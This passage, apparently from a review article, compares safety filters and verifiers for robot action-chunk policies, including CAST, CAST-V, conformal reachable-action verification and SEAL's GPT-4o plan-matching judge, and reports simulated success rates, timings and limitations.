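Most of CAST's advantage comes from the ranking. Taking the first chunk that passes is no better than correcting a single chunk, even though it lets the arm execute an unaltered sample from the policy. Even without a constraint, the ranking networks raised success from 56% to 91%. Testing before ranking made a clear difference only under the limit on effort, where corrections have to be large.

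These results are also a reason not to treat the 0.04 in Römer and colleagues' simulations as typical of control barrier functions. Moroncelli and Roveda's filter, which applies a barrier condition to the chunk, scored 0.61 on a similar can task with a moving obstacle, compared with 0.56 for their unconstrained policy. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the policies, obstacles and filters differ, but they suggest that how much a filter harms performance depends on how far it pushes the arm from its intended path, and that a small detour may do no harm.

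CAST took 15 milliseconds per decision on two processor threads, using a small policy that receives the robot's state. Sampling eight chunks from a large vision-language-action model would take longer. Drawing more chunks can also lower the success rate. With the moving obstacle, it fell from 87% with eight chunks to 77% with 32, because the ranking networks had more chances to overrate a bad chunk. An overrated chunk that passed the test is still safe, provided the prediction errors stay within the margin. For the nut task, though, Moroncelli and Roveda set the margin at the 95th percentile of the errors, so some errors will exceed it.

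### Keeping safe options open

A chunk can pass the test and still lead to a dead end. Moroncelli and Roveda show this with a simulated wheeled robot that had learned to go around an obstacle on either side. They blocked one side with a forbidden zone. Once the robot had committed to that side, only chunks that braked passed the test, and it stopped short of its goal.

The variant CAST-V estimates each chunk's viability, which is the probability that the policy will keep proposing acceptable chunks over the next several decisions. It simulates four continuations of each candidate chunk and executes the highest-ranked candidate for which at least two succeed. Viability is a stricter requirement than a positive safety value, which means only that some control would keep the robot safe. The policy might never propose that control.

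| Method | Wheeled robot, success | Drone, success | Drone, time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 72% | 44% | Not given |
| CAST | 81% | 68% | 2.8 ms |
| CAST-V | 99% | 93% | 136 ms |
| CAST-VL, learned viability | 95% | 98% | 2.9 ms |

With correction alone, the drone never entered the no-fly zone, but it crashed in 56% of runs because changing the thrust disrupted the rest of its flight. For the wheeled robot, looking one, two or four decisions ahead gave no real improvement over CAST, but looking eight decisions ahead (3.2 seconds) nearly eliminated the failures. The lookahead has to be long enough to show which side the robot is committing to.

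CAST-VL replaces the simulations with a network trained on recorded runs, which makes the decision nearly as fast as in plain CAST. The chunk still has to pass the safety test, so if the network overestimates viability, the robot may get stuck, but its next chunk is no less safe. Checking viability can also make a robot too cautious. With the can and a slightly shifted pillar, CAST-V lowered the success rate from 88% to 77%.

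*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar argument for vision-language-action models. Its method favours actions from which the policy is likely to finish the task safely. In six simulated settings, it reduced safety violations while keeping task completion close to that of the unmodified policy.

The fallback caused most of the remaining violations in Moroncelli and Roveda's tests. In the nut task, every run with a violation included a correction or backup that had failed the safety test, and the 554 runs made up entirely of accepted chunks had no violations. In another test, where a pedestrian crossed the wheeled robot's path, CAST's success rate rose from 60% to 81% when the robot used an already tested braking manoeuvre instead of an untested correction. Contacts did not become less frequent, but they all happened after the robot had stopped, which meets the standard of passive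 safety. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

### Enclosing the policy itself

A verifier can check a finished chunk of actions without analyzing the policy that produced it. But to predict later chunks, or how a small sensor error would change the current one, it would have to bound the policy's output over a set of images. Propagating that set through a large image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, takes a lot of computation and gives bounds too loose to use.

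In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by leaving the encoder out of the verification. They freeze it, compress its output to 32 numbers, and measure how much those numbers change when the camera shifts slightly. The measured changes define a box, which they propagate as a zonotope through the remaining layers to enclose the resulting chunks of ten actions. During training, a penalty on the zonotope's width makes those layers less sensitive to camera shifts.

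The guarantee itself comes from conformal prediction. Huang and colleagues took 200 starting situations and gave each one a random camera shift of up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre along each axis. For each they recorded the largest change in any commanded movement over 16 moments of the task. The second-largest of the 200 results is the radius q, and for a new situation and a new random shift,

P(largest change in the commands ≤ q) ≥ 99%

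The median q over three training runs was 0.111 in the policy's command units, compared with 0.191 after ordinary training. Training against deliberately chosen worst cases gave 0.138.

The zonotope is much looser than this. It was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change that a search found inside the same box, and over 500 times as wide for the policies trained in other ways. It also starts from a box fitted to sampled camera shifts, so it doesn't enclose every change that a permitted shift could cause.

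A small q means that the commands stay close to those the policy would have given with a perfectly placed camera, but those commands might themselves lead into an obstacle, so it does not show that the robot is safe. A tracking check could use q as an extra allowance for camera error, but only for the kind of shift in the calibration data. That does not include a new object on the table or a hand in front of the lens. The policy was also unusually easy to analyse, with a small network after the encoder and a single refinement round. It reached the required 85% success on only three of ten tasks, although the version without set-based training did so on only one.

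### Judging whether an action matches a plan in words

Some vision-language-action models write an instruction, such as "pick up the soup", before generating actions, but the actions don't always match it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks for this with SEAL, which draws ten action sequences and simulates each until the model would write its next instruction. GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, then receives the first image of the task, the predicted final image and the written instruction, and judges whether the instruction has been fulfilled. The robot executes the first sequence that passes this check.

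In simulation, SEAL completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks and outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of familiar skills. When the camera viewpoint and background changed, it completed 45% of tasks, over 17 percentage points more than the next-best method. Its predictions came from copies of the simulator, so a real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital replica instead. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where one object hides another.

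A yes from GPT-4o means that the soup appears to be where the instruction says it should be. If the arm knocks over a glass on the way, the final image may show the damage, but GPT-4o is asked only about the soup. If the arm passes a centimetre from someone's face, the final image might not show it. A sequence that fulfils a dangerous instruction would also get a yes. PACS, by contrast, would let the arm put the wrong tin in the basket as long as nobody was in danger.

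Learned judges can also work without written plans. *Pre-VLA* (2026) presents a small network that screens action chunks before the robot executes them. In *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide how many actions of a chunk to execute before requesting a new chunk. They trained it on whether the robot eventually completed the task, so a run that scraped the table but succeeded still counts in the chunk's favour.

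SEAL took 347 milliseconds to judge ten sequences, whereas PACS runs a safety check every millisecond. SEAL is too slow to react to a moving hand, but it may be fast enough for a decision the robot makes once per written instruction. A robot could use SEAL to choose among sequences and PACS for physical safety checks during the motion.
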